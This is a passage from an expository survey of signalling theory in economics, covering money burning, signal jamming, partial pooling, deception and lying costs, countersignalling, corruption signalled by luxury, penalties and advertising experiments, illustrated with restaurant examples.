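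Vesterlund's charities are either good or worthless, so a donor who discovers a worthless one has no reason to hide it. The follower's worry is instead that the first donor never investigated. If a charity is equally likely to be good or worthless and every charity announces the first gift, a first donor who hasn't investigated values the project at half its full worth on average, as Andreoni's leader with bad news does in the example. The credible gift is therefore again about 43 out of 100. The first donor will pay up to 19 to investigate if the charity announces the gift. If no charity announces, the limit is 5, and above that cost nobody investigates and each donor gives 11.1 whether the charity is good or worthless.

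When investigating costs very little, there are also equilibria in which good charities keep the first gift secret, but they raise less money. If donors differ in wealth, a good charity should ask the wealthiest first, and a worthless one must do the same to avoid revealing its quality. *After You* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2003) found that when donors choose their own order, the informed donor may give first without being asked.

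### Hidden spending on results

People may also judge a designer by its results, which it can improve without knowing its own quality. In Bengt Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), neither managers nor their employers know how able the managers are. Employers infer ability from performance, so managers work harder to look able, which economists call *signal jamming*. Heinsalu's *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (2018) corrects some mathematical errors without qualitatively changing the results.

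Suppose critics judge a new restaurant by its takings in the first month, and the owner can secretly pay friends to dine there. The takings *y* are the sum of the restaurant's quality *q*, the hidden spending *a* and luck ε:

*y* = *q* + *a* + ε

Nobody knows *q*. The critics expect hidden spending of *a*\* and subtract it:

estimated quality = average quality + *k*(*y* − *a*\* − average quality)

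The weight *k* lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when luck matters less. Each unit of hidden spending raises the estimate by *k*. If a point of reputation is worth *w* to the owner and hidden spending of *a* costs *a*²/2, the owner keeps spending until the cost of one more unit, *a*, equals its benefit, *wk*. The critics can work this out too, so *a*\* = *wk*.

Let average quality be 50, *k* be ½ and *w* be 4. The owner spends 2, at a cost of 2. If the takings are 58, the critics subtract 2 and estimate the quality at 53, the same estimate they would make from takings of 56 if nobody ever spent anything. If this owner had spent nothing, the takings would have been 56, but the critics would still have subtracted 2 and estimated the quality at 52. The owner would have saved 2 and lost reputation worth 4. The owner therefore keeps spending even though it deceives no one, and would be better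 off if spending were impossible.

Signal jamming works only because the spending is hidden. If critics could see it, they would subtract the actual amount, and their estimate of quality would not depend on it. An owner who does not know the quality would then have no reason to spend. Marble is visible, so signal jamming can't explain why a bank that knows nothing about its own soundness would pay for it.

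Hidden spending should also fall as a record builds up, because each new result changes the estimate less. If luck and quality vary equally, *k* is ½ for the first result but only 1/10 for the ninth. An owner who cared only about the next estimate would cut spending from 2 to 0.4. Critics who don't know how much the owner values reputation can't tell how much to subtract, and good takings may reflect an unusually eager owner. Hidden spending may also be useful in itself. In Holmström's model it is managers' effort, so their concern for their careers can help or harm the employer.

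### Committing before the quality is known

A designer can also set the rules before it learns the quality. Its choice of rules then can't reveal the quality, so the informed-principal problem doesn't arise. In *Money Burning Improves Mediated Communication*, Liu and Yu (2026) study a designer that hands control to a mediator before learning the quality. The mediator could be a smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically. The designer later learns the quality and reports it to the mediator, truthfully or not. The mediator then follows the agreed rule for what message to send and how much of the designer's money to burn.

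In Liu and Yu's main example, a salesman earns a commission of 1 if a customer buys. The customer gains 5 from a good product and loses 5 on a poor one, so she buys only if the chance of a good product is at least one half. Suppose the chance is one quarter. Every salesman wants the sale, so claims about quality can't persuade her. A salesman with a good product could prove it by burning 1, but that would use up his whole commission.

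With a mediator that can burn up to 2, the best rule is as follows:

| Salesman reports | Message to customer | Chance | Burned | Salesman keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | "Recommended" | 60% | 0 | 1 |
| Good | "Certainly good" | 40% | 2 | −1 |
| Poor | "Recommended" | 20% | 0 | 1 |
| Poor | "Not recommended" | 80% | 0 | 0 |

Both reports earn the salesman 0.2 on average, so he has no reason to lie. Half of the recommended products are good, which is just enough for the customer to buy. The burning happens when the customer already has the best possible news. It makes a report of "good" less attractive, which lets the mediator send the other favourable message at no cost.

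A salesman who could choose the message would always pick "recommended", and customers would stop believing it. Voluntary burning therefore earns the salesman nothing, in line with the earlier results on burning money while talking. Under the mediator's rule, a burning limit of 1 or less does not help, but above that the salesman's payoff rises from 0.2 towards one third as the limit increases. If the salesman could also commit to reporting truthfully, the payoff would be 0.5 without burning. Liu and Yu find that burning generally helps in this intermediate case, where the designer can commit to the rule but not to an honest report. They assume that the designer's payoff depends only on what the other side does, not directly on the quality.

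A designer may even gain by choosing not to learn everything. Clark and Li (2024), in *Mechanism Design with Endogenous Principal Learning*, give an example in which three qualities are equally likely:

| Quality | Cost to supplier | Value to buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | 1 |
| Middle | 4 | 5 |
| High | 8 | 7 |

Suppose only middle quality is worth trading. If the supplier knows the quality, any price that covers the cost of middle quality also makes low quality profitable to supply, so the buyer refuses to trade. Now suppose the supplier learns only whether the quality is middle or not. If it is not, the supplier expects a cost of 5.5 and won't sell at a price of 5. The buyer can then safely pay 5, because only middle quality is for sale at that price. This requires the buyer to know how little the supplier has learned, for example by observing the size of its quality-control team.

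### When participants bear the waste

In screening, the participants may bear the waste. Stiglitz imagined an insurer that moved to the fifth floor of a building with no lift, so that only people with strong hearts would apply.

The simplest way to find out who wants something most is usually to charge for it. Hartline and Roughgarden's *Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning* (2008) considers settings where payment is undesirable or technically impossible, as in many computer networks. Participants can instead show how much they want something by wasting time or computing power, for example. Unlike a payment, which someone else receives, this waste benefits no one, so the designer wants to maximise the value of the outcome minus the waste. Fotakis, Tsipras and colleagues call this difference the residual surplus in *Efficient Money Burning in General Domains*.

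Suppose two people apply for one free ticket. Each values it at either 1 or *h*, with equal probability, and only the applicant knows which. The organiser can hold a lottery, or give the ticket to whoever queues and draw lots if both or neither do. If the other applicant queues only when their value is *h*, an applicant with the low value wins a quarter of the time without queueing and three quarters of the time by queueing. Queueing must therefore take time worth at least ½ to deter low-value applicants.

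| High value *h* | Net value of lottery | Value of ticket with queue | Effort wasted | Net value of queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The queue always puts the ticket in better hands, but it is worth the waste only if *h* is above 3.

*What money can't buy* (Condorelli 2012) generalizes this trade-off. The best rule depends on the *hazard rate*, the likelihood that an applicant's value is close to a given level if it is at least that high. When the hazard rate rises with value, very high values are rare, and the designer should rank applicants by how much it already expects them to value the item, which amounts to a lottery if they all look alike. When the hazard rate falls, a few applicants may value the item far more than the rest, and the designer should give it to those who bear the highest costs among similar applicants. In general,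 the best rule combines lotteries with costly competition.

Waste can also help direct money to people who need it. Dworczak (2025), in *How to Allocate Money?*, compares equal payments for everyone with larger payments for those who complete a pointless task, such as filling out forms. Requiring the task is better if the people who find it least burdensome value money, on average, more than twice as highly as the population does. The factor of two is easy to explain if the task's burden, measured in money, starts at zero and is evenly spread across people. People will do the task for a small bonus only if the burden is less than the bonus, so on average the task uses up half the bonus.

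Hartline and Roughgarden also set a limit on how much value such waste has to destroy. *Resource Burning for Permissionless Systems* (Gupta, Saia and Young, 2020) reports their result that, under certain conditions, *n* bidders competing for *k* items can keep a share of the best possible total value at least proportional to 1/(1 + log(*n*/*k*)). Going from 10 to 100 bidders per item lowers this guarantee by only about 40%. Hartline and Roughgarden call the loss "relatively modest", provided the designer uses the best mechanism. The total waste can still be large. Gupta and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2012 people spent 150,000 hours a day solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs.

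*Mechanism Design under Costly Signaling* (Li and Qiu, 2023) shows that identifying the likely winner first and asking only that person to prove their quality can waste more than letting losers spend as much as winners. In the paper's example, two applicants compete for an item worth 1, and each is equally likely to be strong or weak. Without effort, a strong applicant can score up to ½ on a test and a weak one scores 0. Raising the score by *x* costs *x*²/2. The designer gives the item to a strong applicant if there is one, and draws lots between equals.

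| | Score required of strong applicant | Expected cost to weak imitator | Expected cost to strong applicant | Strong applicant's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the winner takes the test | 1.15 | 0.5 | 0.161 | 0.589 |
| Everyone takes the test | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.625 |

Both rules impose just enough expected cost to deter a weak applicant from posing as strong. If only the winner takes the test, the required score must be higher to offset the chance of not having to take it. A strong applicant's head start saves proportionally less at the higher score, so the honest signal costs more. Li and Qiu prove that open competition is at least as good whenever this kind of uncertainty about the required signal hurts stronger applicants relatively more. If the signal costs everyone the same, as burned money does, applicants are equally well off under either rule.

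## How the models treat deception

In a separating equilibrium, no restaurant with bad food has a grand chandelier, because the chandelier costs at least 80 and a bad restaurant gains only 80 when visitors trust it. This assumes that the bad restaurant benefits from trust only through first visits, pays for its own chandelier, and cannot find a cheaper luxury that visitors would also trust.

### Theft

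Trusted restaurants can also take deposits for weddings and banquets. A good restaurant spends the deposits on the banquets, so its gain from trust stays at 160. A poor one keeps the money and closes, which costs it nothing because its visitors never return anyway. If it can take *D* in deposits, a luxury separates the two only if

80 + *D* ≤ cost of the luxury ≤ 160

With deposits of 50, only luxuries that cost between 130 and 160 still work. With deposits of 80, the luxury would have to cost exactly 160, and both restaurants would be indifferent to buying it. With deposits above 80, no luxury satisfies both constraints. With deposits of 120, for example, the poor restaurant gains 200 from trust, so it would pay more than the good one for any luxury that earned trust.

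Rational visitors would then ignore chandeliers, but this would not protect them from the thief, because they still couldn't tell the restaurants apart and would treat each one as average. If 40% of restaurants are good, and visits and deposits both rise in proportion to visitors' confidence, each restaurant draws 52 first visits and deposits of 48. The thief takes in 100, compared with 20 if visitors recognised it.

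In the pooling equilibrium where every restaurant spends 30 on luxuries, the thief may have a chandelier too. The intuitive criterion no longer rules this equilibrium out when the thief can steal deposits. A good restaurant would gain 96 by moving from average to full confidence, while the thief would gain 120, with 48 from visits and 72 from deposits. The thief would therefore match any extra spending that was worthwhile for the good restaurant.

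### Other people's money

The owner of a failing restaurant may buy the chandelier on credit and leave the supplier unpaid. Suppose a poor owner bears only a share *s* of the cost, while a good owner stays in business and pays in full. A luxury that costs *L* deters the poor owner if *sL* is at least 80, and the good owner will buy it if *L* is at most 160. Both conditions hold when *L* is between 80/*s* and 160, which is possible only if *s* is at least one half.

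| Share of the cost borne by a poor owner | Luxuries that separate | Good restaurant keeps, with the cheapest of these |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 to 160 | 120 |
| 80% | 100 to 160 | 100 |
| 50% | 160 only | 40 |
| 40% | none | – |

The good restaurant's profit falls long before separation fails, because it has to buy a more expensive chandelier to prove its quality. At a share of 50%, it is left with only 40, which is what it would earn if nobody trusted it.

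Separation fails because the two owners pay different shares of the cost. If both paid only half, luxuries priced between 160 and 320 would separate them, and visitors would learn to expect more expensive chandeliers. The creditors or clients who paid the other half would be worse off, but the signal would still be honest.

Theft and borrowed money together make separation harder than either does alone. With both, separation requires 80 + *D* to be no more than 160*s*, where *D* is deposits and *s* is the share of the cost that a poor owner bears. If that share is three quarters, deposits above 40 make separation impossible.

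### A luxury that is too cheap

Now suppose that nobody steals and every owner pays in full, but the only luxury on sale costs 40. One restaurant in five is good. Twenty visitors come to any restaurant whatever they believe about its quality, and another 80 come only if they think the chance of a good meal is at least one half.

Suppose 20 of 100 restaurants are good and 80 are poor. If only the good ones bought the luxury, all the waverers would trust it, and a poor restaurant could gain 80 visits by spending 40, so some would imitate. If all the poor restaurants did, only 20% of the luxurious restaurants would be good, the waverers would stay away, and each poor restaurant would have wasted its 40. In the stable outcome, some but not all of the poor restaurants buy the luxury.

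If a share *q* of the poor restaurants imitate, the chance that a luxurious restaurant is good is

20 / (20 + 80*q*)

This equals one half when *q* is one quarter. In that case, 20 poor restaurants and the 20 good ones have the luxury, and the waverers are indifferent between coming and staying at home.

Poor restaurants must also be indifferent between buying the luxury and going without it, and this determines how many waverers come. The luxury costs them 40 and each visit earns them 1, so it must bring in exactly 40 waverers, half of the total.

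| | Restaurants | Waverers each attracts | Earnings after luxury | Earnings after switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, with luxury | 20 | 40 | 60 × 2 − 40 = 80 | 40 |
| Poor, with luxury | 20 | 40 | 60 − 40 = 20 | 20 |
| Poor, plain | 60 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

This is the partial pooling mentioned earlier. The imitators make no more money than the honest poor restaurants, because they spend everything they take from the waverers on chandeliers. There is also an equilibrium in which nobody buys the luxury and the waverers stay at home.

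Making the luxury a little more expensive does not reduce imitation. If it cost 60, a quarter of the poor restaurants would still buy it, because that share depends only on how common good restaurants are and how confident the waverers need to be. But 60 waverers would have to come to each luxurious restaurant to make imitation worthwhile, so more of them would get a bad meal. Poor restaurants stop imitating only when the cost reaches 80.

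Imitation also increases when good restaurants are more common. If 40 of the 100 were good, 40 of the 60 poor ones could imitate them before the waverers lost confidence, or two thirds instead of a quarter.

### Wrong in single cases, right on average

The waverers in this example know that half of the luxurious restaurants are poor, so a waverer who enters one of the 20 imitators thinks it has a 50% chance of being good. If the restaurant had been plain, the waverer would have known it was poor. It seems natural to call this deception, even though the waverer has made no mistake in reasoning.

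Sobel (2020), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, defines lying and deception so that an action can deceive without being a lie. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. An action is deceptive if another available action would have left the receiver with beliefs closer to the truth, and damaging if another would have led the receiver to a better decision. The imitator's chandelier is deceptive and damaging, but it isn't a lie, because a chandelier has no agreed meaning that could be false.

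By this definition, there is no deception in a separating equilibrium, because every belief is accurate. There is also none if visitors ignore chandeliers, because nothing the restaurant buys can then change their beliefs. Pooling can be deceptive, though. In the equilibrium where every restaurant spends 30, a low-quality restaurant could reveal its quality by not buying chandeliers, but it spends the 30 to avoid doing so.

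The visitors' beliefs are right on average. They put the chance of quality at 50% for 40 of the restaurants and at zero for the other 60, which averages 20%, the true figure. The waverers, who insist on a 50% chance of quality, break even because they lose as much from a bad meal as they gain from a good one and get equal numbers of each. The poor restaurants mislead individual visitors without making visitors as a group worse off than if they had stayed at home.

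### Naive visitors

Some visitors may believe that any restaurant with a chandelier is good. Suppose 20 of the 80 waverers are naive in this way. An imitator still needs 40 waverers to cover its costs, so 20 of the 60 rational ones come too, and a quarter of the poor restaurants imitate, as before. The naive visitors get a good meal half the time. The rational visitors' scepticism protects them by keeping further imitators out.

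This protection fails once more than 40 waverers are naive. With 50 naive waverers, an imitator earns 20 + 50 − 40 = 30 even if no rational waverer comes, more than the 20 it earns by staying plain. All 80 poor restaurants therefore buy the luxury. Rational waverers know that only one luxurious restaurant in five is good and stay at home, while the naive ones keep coming and get a bad meal four times out of five. The deception is profitable for the poor restaurants, and visitors lose from it on average.

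But naive visitors are safe if the luxury costs more than 80. The incentive constraint is calculated as if everyone believes the signal, so a luxury that satisfies it deters imitation no matter how credulous the public is.

### Spending that participants see only in part

Consumers can't see a firm's advertising budget the way visitors can see a chandelier. They see a few of the firm's advertisements and must guess how many others there were. In *I'm Not a High-Quality Firm* (Hertzendorf 1993), a monopolist can signal quality through its price and its advertising, but consumers observe the advertising with error. A low-quality firm can exploit their ignorance by partly imitating a high-quality one.

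For example, suppose 40% of restaurants are good, and that good ones buy enough advertising to reach half of the public, while poor ones buy enough to reach a fifth. Someone who sees a restaurant's advertisement should put the chance that it is good at 0.20/0.32, or about 63%, and someone who doesn't see one should put it at 0.20/0.68, or about 29%. Both remain uncertain, because a poor restaurant's advertisement looks like a good one's, and a good restaurant's advertising misses half of the public.

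In Hertzendorf's model, the monopolist never signals quality with price and advertising together. Bagwell explains that if the price already revealed the quality, a firm would lose nothing by cutting its advertising, because consumers would not notice the cut and would not change their minds about the quality if they did. Firms therefore advertise only when the price reveals nothing about quality.

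The same problem may explain why firms hire celebrities. A viewer who sees one ordinary commercial can infer only that the firm paid to show it, but a viewer who sees Elton John in it can infer that the firm spent millions. *A Game Theory Model of Celebrity Endorsements* (Hertzendorf, 1996) adds this option to the model. A low-quality firm that hired a cheaper celebrity would reveal its low quality and waste its money, so if it advertises at all, it spends as much on the celebrity as a high-quality firm does. It can save money only by showing the commercial fewer times, because viewers can't count the showings. As viewers miss more of the commercials, the firm tends to spend more on air time and less on the celebrity, because a celebrity can't influence viewers who miss the commercial.

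### Owners who differ in two respects

So far, a restaurant's type has been only its quality. In *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), senders differ in both their *natural action*, which is what they would do if nobody were watching, and their *gaming ability*, which determines how easily they can do more than that. Suppose diners value an owner's care for detail. A careful owner decorates well even without an audience, but a careless owner with a talent for appearances can also decorate well when diners are watching. Single crossing fails because diners see only the spending, and either trait can raise it.

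When more depends on the signal, the spending reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. A simple version appears in slides for Frankel and Kartik (2020), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. Let η be an owner's natural spending and γ the owner's gaming ability, and let β measure how strongly diners' opinions respond to what they see. The visible spending is

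*x* = η + *m*βγ

where *m* is higher when the stakes are higher or the signal is easier to manipulate. If η and γ are unrelated and vary equally, the best response for diners is to set

β = 1/(1 + *m*²β²)

The solution is β = ½ when *m* is 2 and β = 0.2 when *m* is 10. In this version, β is also the share of the variation in spending that comes from natural differences, so that share falls as the stakes rise. Diners know this and give décor less weight, but they can't recover the lost information.

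When types differ only in quality, by contrast, higher stakes increase the waste but leave the signal fully informative. Frankel and Kartik also find that adding an audience can leave the existing one less informed. If investors start to judge restaurants by their décor too, owners have more reason to game it, and diners may learn less.

### When lying is costly

A designer may bear a cost for making explicit claims that are false. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) notes that this cost can come from penalties after an audit, the effort of falsifying evidence, or a dislike of lying. He assumes that telling the truth costs least and that each further exaggeration costs more than the last.

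Take the supplier from the earlier cheap-talk example, who knows the right order *t*, between 0 and 1, and wants the shop to order 0.1 more. Suppose a claim of ρ costs the supplier *k*(ρ − *t*)². If the shop works out the truth from the claim, then the supplier must not gain by claiming slightly more, which requires

*k*(ρ − *t*) × dρ/d*t* = 0.1

For most values of *t*, the supplier exaggerates by a constant 0.1/*k*, so the claim rises one for one with the truth. With *k* = 1, a supplier who knows that the right order is 0.5 claims about 0.6, and the shop subtracts 0.1 and orders 0.5. The shop is not deceived, but the supplier would still do worse by telling the truth, because a claim of 0.5 would bring an order of only 0.4.

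Suppliers can't keep exaggerating all the way up the scale, because no claim can exceed 1. When the right order is above about 0.86, every supplier claims 1 and the shop orders 0.93. Kartik shows that some pooling of this kind remains at the top for any finite cost of lying. A higher *k* reduces both the pooling and the exaggeration, while a very low *k* leads to extreme exaggeration and pooling nearly everywhere.

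In this example, the supplier loses about 0.02 on average when it conveys information through lying costs, compared with 0.11 when it burns enough money to reveal everything. A claim costs a supplier more the further it is from the truth, whereas burning a given sum costs every supplier the same. Kartik, in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, calls the first kind of signalling discriminatory and the second non-discriminatory.

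A chance that the receiver is naive can have the same effect as a lying cost. If the shop believes every word with probability *q*, exaggeration risks an order larger than even the supplier wants. Kartik shows that this is equivalent to a lying cost with *k* = *q*/(1 − *q*), so an even chance of a naive shop gives *k* = 1. But the supplier holds back because it dislikes very large orders. A poor restaurant wants as much trust as it can get, so naive visitors only encourage it to exaggerate.

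### When the best spend less than the middling

In the models so far, a better type never spends less than a worse one if single crossing holds. *Too Cool for School?* (Feltovich, Harbaugh and To, 1998) shows that a better type can spend less when participants have some other information about quality. In its example, job applicants can mention good school grades at an interview. Low, medium and high types are equally common and produce 100, 600 and 900. Mentioning good grades is free for medium and high types, who have them, but costs low types 600 because the employer may catch them lying. The employer will also hear from the applicant's former boss, who recommends all high types, half of the medium types and no low types.

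Suppose the employer believes that only medium types mention their grades. The employer will then take a silent applicant for a high type if they have a recommendation and for a low type if they don't.

| Type | Expected pay after mentioning grades | Expected pay after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 600 − 600 = 0 | 100 |
| Medium | 600 | ½ × 900 + ½ × 100 = 500 |
| High | 600 | 900 |

Each type does what the employer expects. High types stay silent because they can rely on the recommendation, while medium types won't risk silence. Feltovich and colleagues use the term *countersignalling* for high types sending the same signal as low types to distinguish themselves from medium types.

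In another equilibrium, medium and high types both mention their grades, and high types earn 800 on average and medium types 700. The logic of the intuitive criterion rules this equilibrium out. Only a high type could gain by not mentioning grades, since a medium type who stayed silent would get at most 500. The employer should therefore infer that a silent applicant with a recommendation is a high type, and pay 900.

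With these numbers, countersignalling survives as long as the boss, in making recommendations, misjudges no more than a quarter of the high types and a quarter of the low ones. It can also collapse if mentioning grades costs medium types more than 100, because they then stop doing so and high types have no reason to avoid the signal.

For restaurants, reviews could serve as the recommendation. An excellent restaurant might stay plain and rely on its reviews, while a middling one buys a chandelier so that nobody takes it for a bad one. A visitor who has read the reviews should regard the chandelier as a sign of middling quality, but one who hasn't can't tell the best restaurants from the worst, because both are plain.

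Sadowski (2016), in *Overeagerness*, reaches a similar conclusion without any outside information. In one application, a bank sends out a brochure for a cheap loan and can add a promise of free mobile phones to attract attention. A low-quality bank depends on the brochure because nobody recommends it, so it offers the phones. A high-quality bank also gets customers by word of mouth, so it loses less if some readers overlook its brochure, and it may leave the phones out to avoid looking desperate. The low-quality bank spends more here because it has more to lose if its brochure is overlooked. The restaurant example leaves out this motive, since every restaurant gets the same 20 visitors if nobody trusts it.

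### Luxury as an invitation to bribe

Luxury spending can also truthfully signal that an official is corrupt. Zárate (2021), in *Signaling corruption through conspicuous consumption*, begins with public officials who display wealth far beyond their salaries. One, an Argentine transport secretary, was repeatedly seen on a yacht and in a private aeroplane, and was later found guilty of taking bribes. Such displays invite investigation, but in Zárate's model officials take that risk to show firms that they accept bribes.

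Two firms compete for a government contract. Each knows its own cost, which is between 0 and some maximum. An honest official gives the contract to the firm with the lowest price and reports any firm that offers a bribe. A corrupt one gives it to the firm that offers the largest bribe and lets that firm charge the whole budget. If firms can't tell which official they face, only those with high costs offer bribes, because they have little chance of winning on price. Because fewer firms offer bribes, the bribes are also smaller.

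Suppose the maximum cost is 90 and the budget is 120. If the official buys a luxury and the two firms take it as a sign of corruption, both offer bribes. The winning bribe averages the budget minus two thirds of the maximum cost, which is 60 here, so a corrupt official will pay up to 60 for the luxury. An honest official gains nothing from attracting bribes, so firms can tell the two types of official apart even if the luxury is cheap.

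With the signal, the firm with the lower cost now always wins the contract. But the government pays 120 under a corrupt official, compared with an average of 60 under an honest one, and the difference goes to bribes. The government can limit this overpayment by setting a lower budget, but it then sometimes fails to award a worthwhile contract.

Firms may also infer from an official's luxury how safe it is to bribe that official. In *Corruption and the public display of wealth* (Fabrizi and Lippert, 2017), firms are unsure how likely an official is to be audited. If officials have enough bargaining power over the firms, those with a low audit risk display their wealth and those with a high risk do not.

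Zárate's model leaves out the risk that luxury leads to a conviction, on the grounds that this risk is small where courts are weak. Where courts are stronger, it may be the main consideration. Di Tella and Weinschelbaum (2005), in *A Note on Wealth as a Corruption-Controlling Device*, observe that the overwhelming majority of corrupt politicians who faced punishment had consumed more than they could plausibly afford. They add that luxury is weaker evidence against an official who was already rich. That official could advertise to firms at less risk, but firms would also learn less from the display.

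### Changing the constraints

Rules against deception can be compared by asking which part of the incentive constraint they change. With theft, borrowed money and an expected penalty *f* for poor restaurants that present themselves as good, a luxury that costs *L* separates if

80 + *D* − *f* ≤ *sL* and *L* ≤ 160

The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance that an audit catches the offender. Without a penalty, no luxury separates a good restaurant from the thief that can steal 120 and pays for its own chandelier. If one offender in four has to pay a fine of 400, the expected penalty is 100, and luxuries costing between 100 and 160 separate the two again. An expected penalty of more than 200 would deter the thief from claiming quality even if the claim were free, so good restaurants would not need luxuries.

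Large fines, like guarantees, only work if the offender can pay, and a thief may have spent the money or left the country. If the authorities could never collect more than 50, the thief would gain 150 from trust even if they caught every offender, so only spending between 150 and 160 on luxuries would separate good restaurants from thieves. If they caught half, the thief would gain 175 and no amount of spending would separate them. Audits therefore have to happen before the money disappears. They also have to be accurate, since mistakes reduce what a good restaurant gains from trust. If auditors inspected one in four good restaurants and wrongly imposed the fine of 400 on a tenth of those inspected, the upper limit would fall from 160 to 150.

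A penalty for false statements also applies only when someone makes a statement. The restaurant with poor food and a chandelier has not lied in Sobel's sense, so a law against lying applies to it only if it also claims in words that its food is good.

Delayed payment reduces *D* directly, without relying on catching anyone. If customers paid the deposits to a third party, who released only a third of the 120 before the banquet, the thief could take 40 and would gain 120 from trust. Spending between 120 and 160 on luxuries would then separate the good restaurant from the thief. But a good restaurant may need the deposits to buy food.

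Limits on spending clients' money raise *s*. A rule that made poor owners pay for their own luxuries would restore the original range of 80 to 160, if nothing else could be stolen. A cap on luxury spending would reduce waste but also protect imitators. If no restaurant could spend more than 40, good ones could no longer buy a luxury that poor ones would not imitate, and could at best achieve the partial pooling described above.

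Participants can also reduce gaming by committing to respond less strongly. In the version of muddled information with *m* = 2, a restaurant guide that responded to décor as strongly as the evidence justified would set β at 0.5 and have an average squared error of 0.50. If it committed to a β of about 0.42, owners would game the décor less, and the error would fall to 0.46. Frankel and Kartik show that a weaker response is always better in their linear model, and that the improvement can be much larger in other cases. But the guide has to keep to its rule even though, once the owners have decorated, it would do better to give the décor more weight. Owners who expected it to do that would go back to gaming the décor. Individual diners can hardly make such a commitment.

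### When stricter penalties harm buyers

Penalties that make claims more truthful do not always benefit buyers, because a seller that can prove its quality can charge more for it. Suppose two restaurants compete on price and have no serving costs. A meal is worth 10 at one and 4 at the other.

If false claims go unpunished, both restaurants say they are the better one, and buyers can't tell them apart. As long as buyers also infer nothing from prices, competition drives the price to zero, and a buyer gets a meal worth 7 on average for free. If a strict penalty stops the worse restaurant from lying, the better one can charge 6 for its meal, which is worth 10, because the alternative is a free meal worth 4. Every buyer is then left with 4 instead of 7.

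One reply is that the penalty still increases total value from 7 to 10 per meal, and that what buyers lose goes to the better restaurant. A stronger reply is that if the better restaurant had to spend money in advance to become better, it would not do so in a market where the price always fell to zero. Both restaurants would then serve meals worth 4, and buyers would get 4 with or without the penalty. With the penalty, a restaurant that invested could earn 6 per meal, which might make the investment worthwhile.

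The argument also depends on competition. If a single restaurant persuaded naive buyers to pay 10 for a meal worth 4, each would lose 6, and a penalty that stopped this would help them.

Penalties can also lead poor designers to be vague instead of lying. Suppose there are ten restaurants. Four owners know that their food is good, four know that it is poor, and two don't know. One of those two has a good restaurant. If lying is safe, eight owners say that their food is good and two say that they are unsure, and a restaurant has a 50% chance of being good whichever its owner says. If the law punishes lies but can't establish what an owner knew, the four poor owners say that they are unsure too. A claim of quality is now reliable, but only one in six of the owners who say they are unsure has a good restaurant. A visitor who will eat only where the chance of good food is at least one half gains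 overall because they can avoid the poor restaurants, but the owners who really are unsure lose their customers.

A moderate penalty can even increase the number of bad meals. Suppose that, in the example where the luxury costs 40, poor restaurants that buy it also face an expected fine of 20. Imitation then costs them 60 in total. A quarter of the poor restaurants still imitate, but each now attracts 60 waverers instead of 40, so the number of waverers who get a bad meal rises from 800 to 1,200. Waverers are no worse off on average, because the number who get a good meal rises by the same amount. A regulator who counted complaints might still conclude that the fine had failed and abolish it, although an expected fine of just over 40 would have stopped all imitation.

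## Laboratory experiments

The models assume that participants can work out what a chandelier is worth to a good restaurant and to a poor one, and judge the restaurant accordingly. Consumer researchers have tested this by telling people about a firm's spending and asking how good they expect its product to be. Experimental economists have tested it by paying people to play signalling games in which bad guesses and wasted money reduce their earnings.

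### How people read an expensive campaign

Kirmani and Wright (1989), in *Money Talks*, ran six experiments in which people learned details of a new product's advertising campaign that hinted at the campaign's cost. Under some conditions, the details made people think about the expense, which affected the quality they predicted. Some subjects first read a magazine article about the link between advertising costs and quality, but those who had not read it were just as likely to infer high quality from high expense, according to Kirmani, Lee and Yoon (2004) in *Procedural Priming Effects on Spontaneous Inference Formation*.

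People seem to link advertising costs to quality without thinking about incentive constraints. In *The Effect of Perceived Advertising Costs on Brand Perceptions*, Kirmani (1990) showed subjects an advertisement for a new product. Subjects judged quality as if expensive advertising meant a good product, but few could state this rule. They seem to have taken the expense as a sign of effort, and the effort as a sign that the firm believed in its product. Kirmani and colleagues think this comes from a more general rule that anyone who puts a lot of effort into a cause must believe in it. In their own experiment, bringing this rule to mind in a setting unrelated to advertising affected whether subjects spontaneously linked advertising costs to quality.

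This shortcut is right in only some of the cases the models cover. A firm's confidence is good evidence only if the firm knows its own quality, and the publisher of a first novel may be confident but wrong. A thief will also put effort into a campaign. People may also not use the shortcut when they have other information. Kirmani and colleagues describe an experiment by Broniarczyk and Alba in which subjects saw both prices and advertising costs. The subjects relied little on advertising costs, even though these were the better guide to quality in the data.

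### When more spending is worse news

Kirmani's 1990 study also found that people compare a campaign's cost with what they think is normal for that kind of product. Perceived quality rises with apparent cost up to a point and then falls. This relationship depends on how involved people are with the product and how informative the advertisement is.

Kirmani (1997), in *Advertising Repetition as a Signal of Quality*, tested the same idea by varying how often an advertisement for an unfamiliar brand appeared and whether it was in colour. People took repetition as a sign of commitment up to a point, but at very high levels they began to doubt the manufacturer's confidence in the product. Kirmani found that perceived effort and confidence explained the result, rather than irritation or boredom at seeing the same advertisement. In a review of this research, *No Pain, No Gain*, Kirmani and Rao (2000)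 say that people may read very high spending before a launch as desperation.

In a simple separating equilibrium, higher spending never indicates lower quality, because better types never spend less. The inverted U is inconsistent with this, but it can occur in richer models. For example, suppose a good restaurant gains 160 from trust, so it would never spend more than that on a luxury, and a thief who can take deposits of 120 gains 200. Only the thief could profit after spending 180, so visitors should stay away from a restaurant that spends that much. The low-quality bank in Sadowski's model of overeagerness also spends more than the high-quality one.

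The inverted U can also make separation impossible. The good restaurant has to spend at least 80 to deter imitators, but if visitors start to suspect desperation at 70, spending 80 will lose their trust. Poor restaurants can profitably copy anything below 70. Visitors' suspicion then has the same effect as the cap on luxury spending discussed earlier. Because people judge spending against the norm for the product, a sum that reassures them in one trade may alarm them in another.

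These studies can't show whether the subjects judged quality correctly, because the researcher chose how much the firm appeared to spend and there was no real firm whose quality could have influenced that choice.

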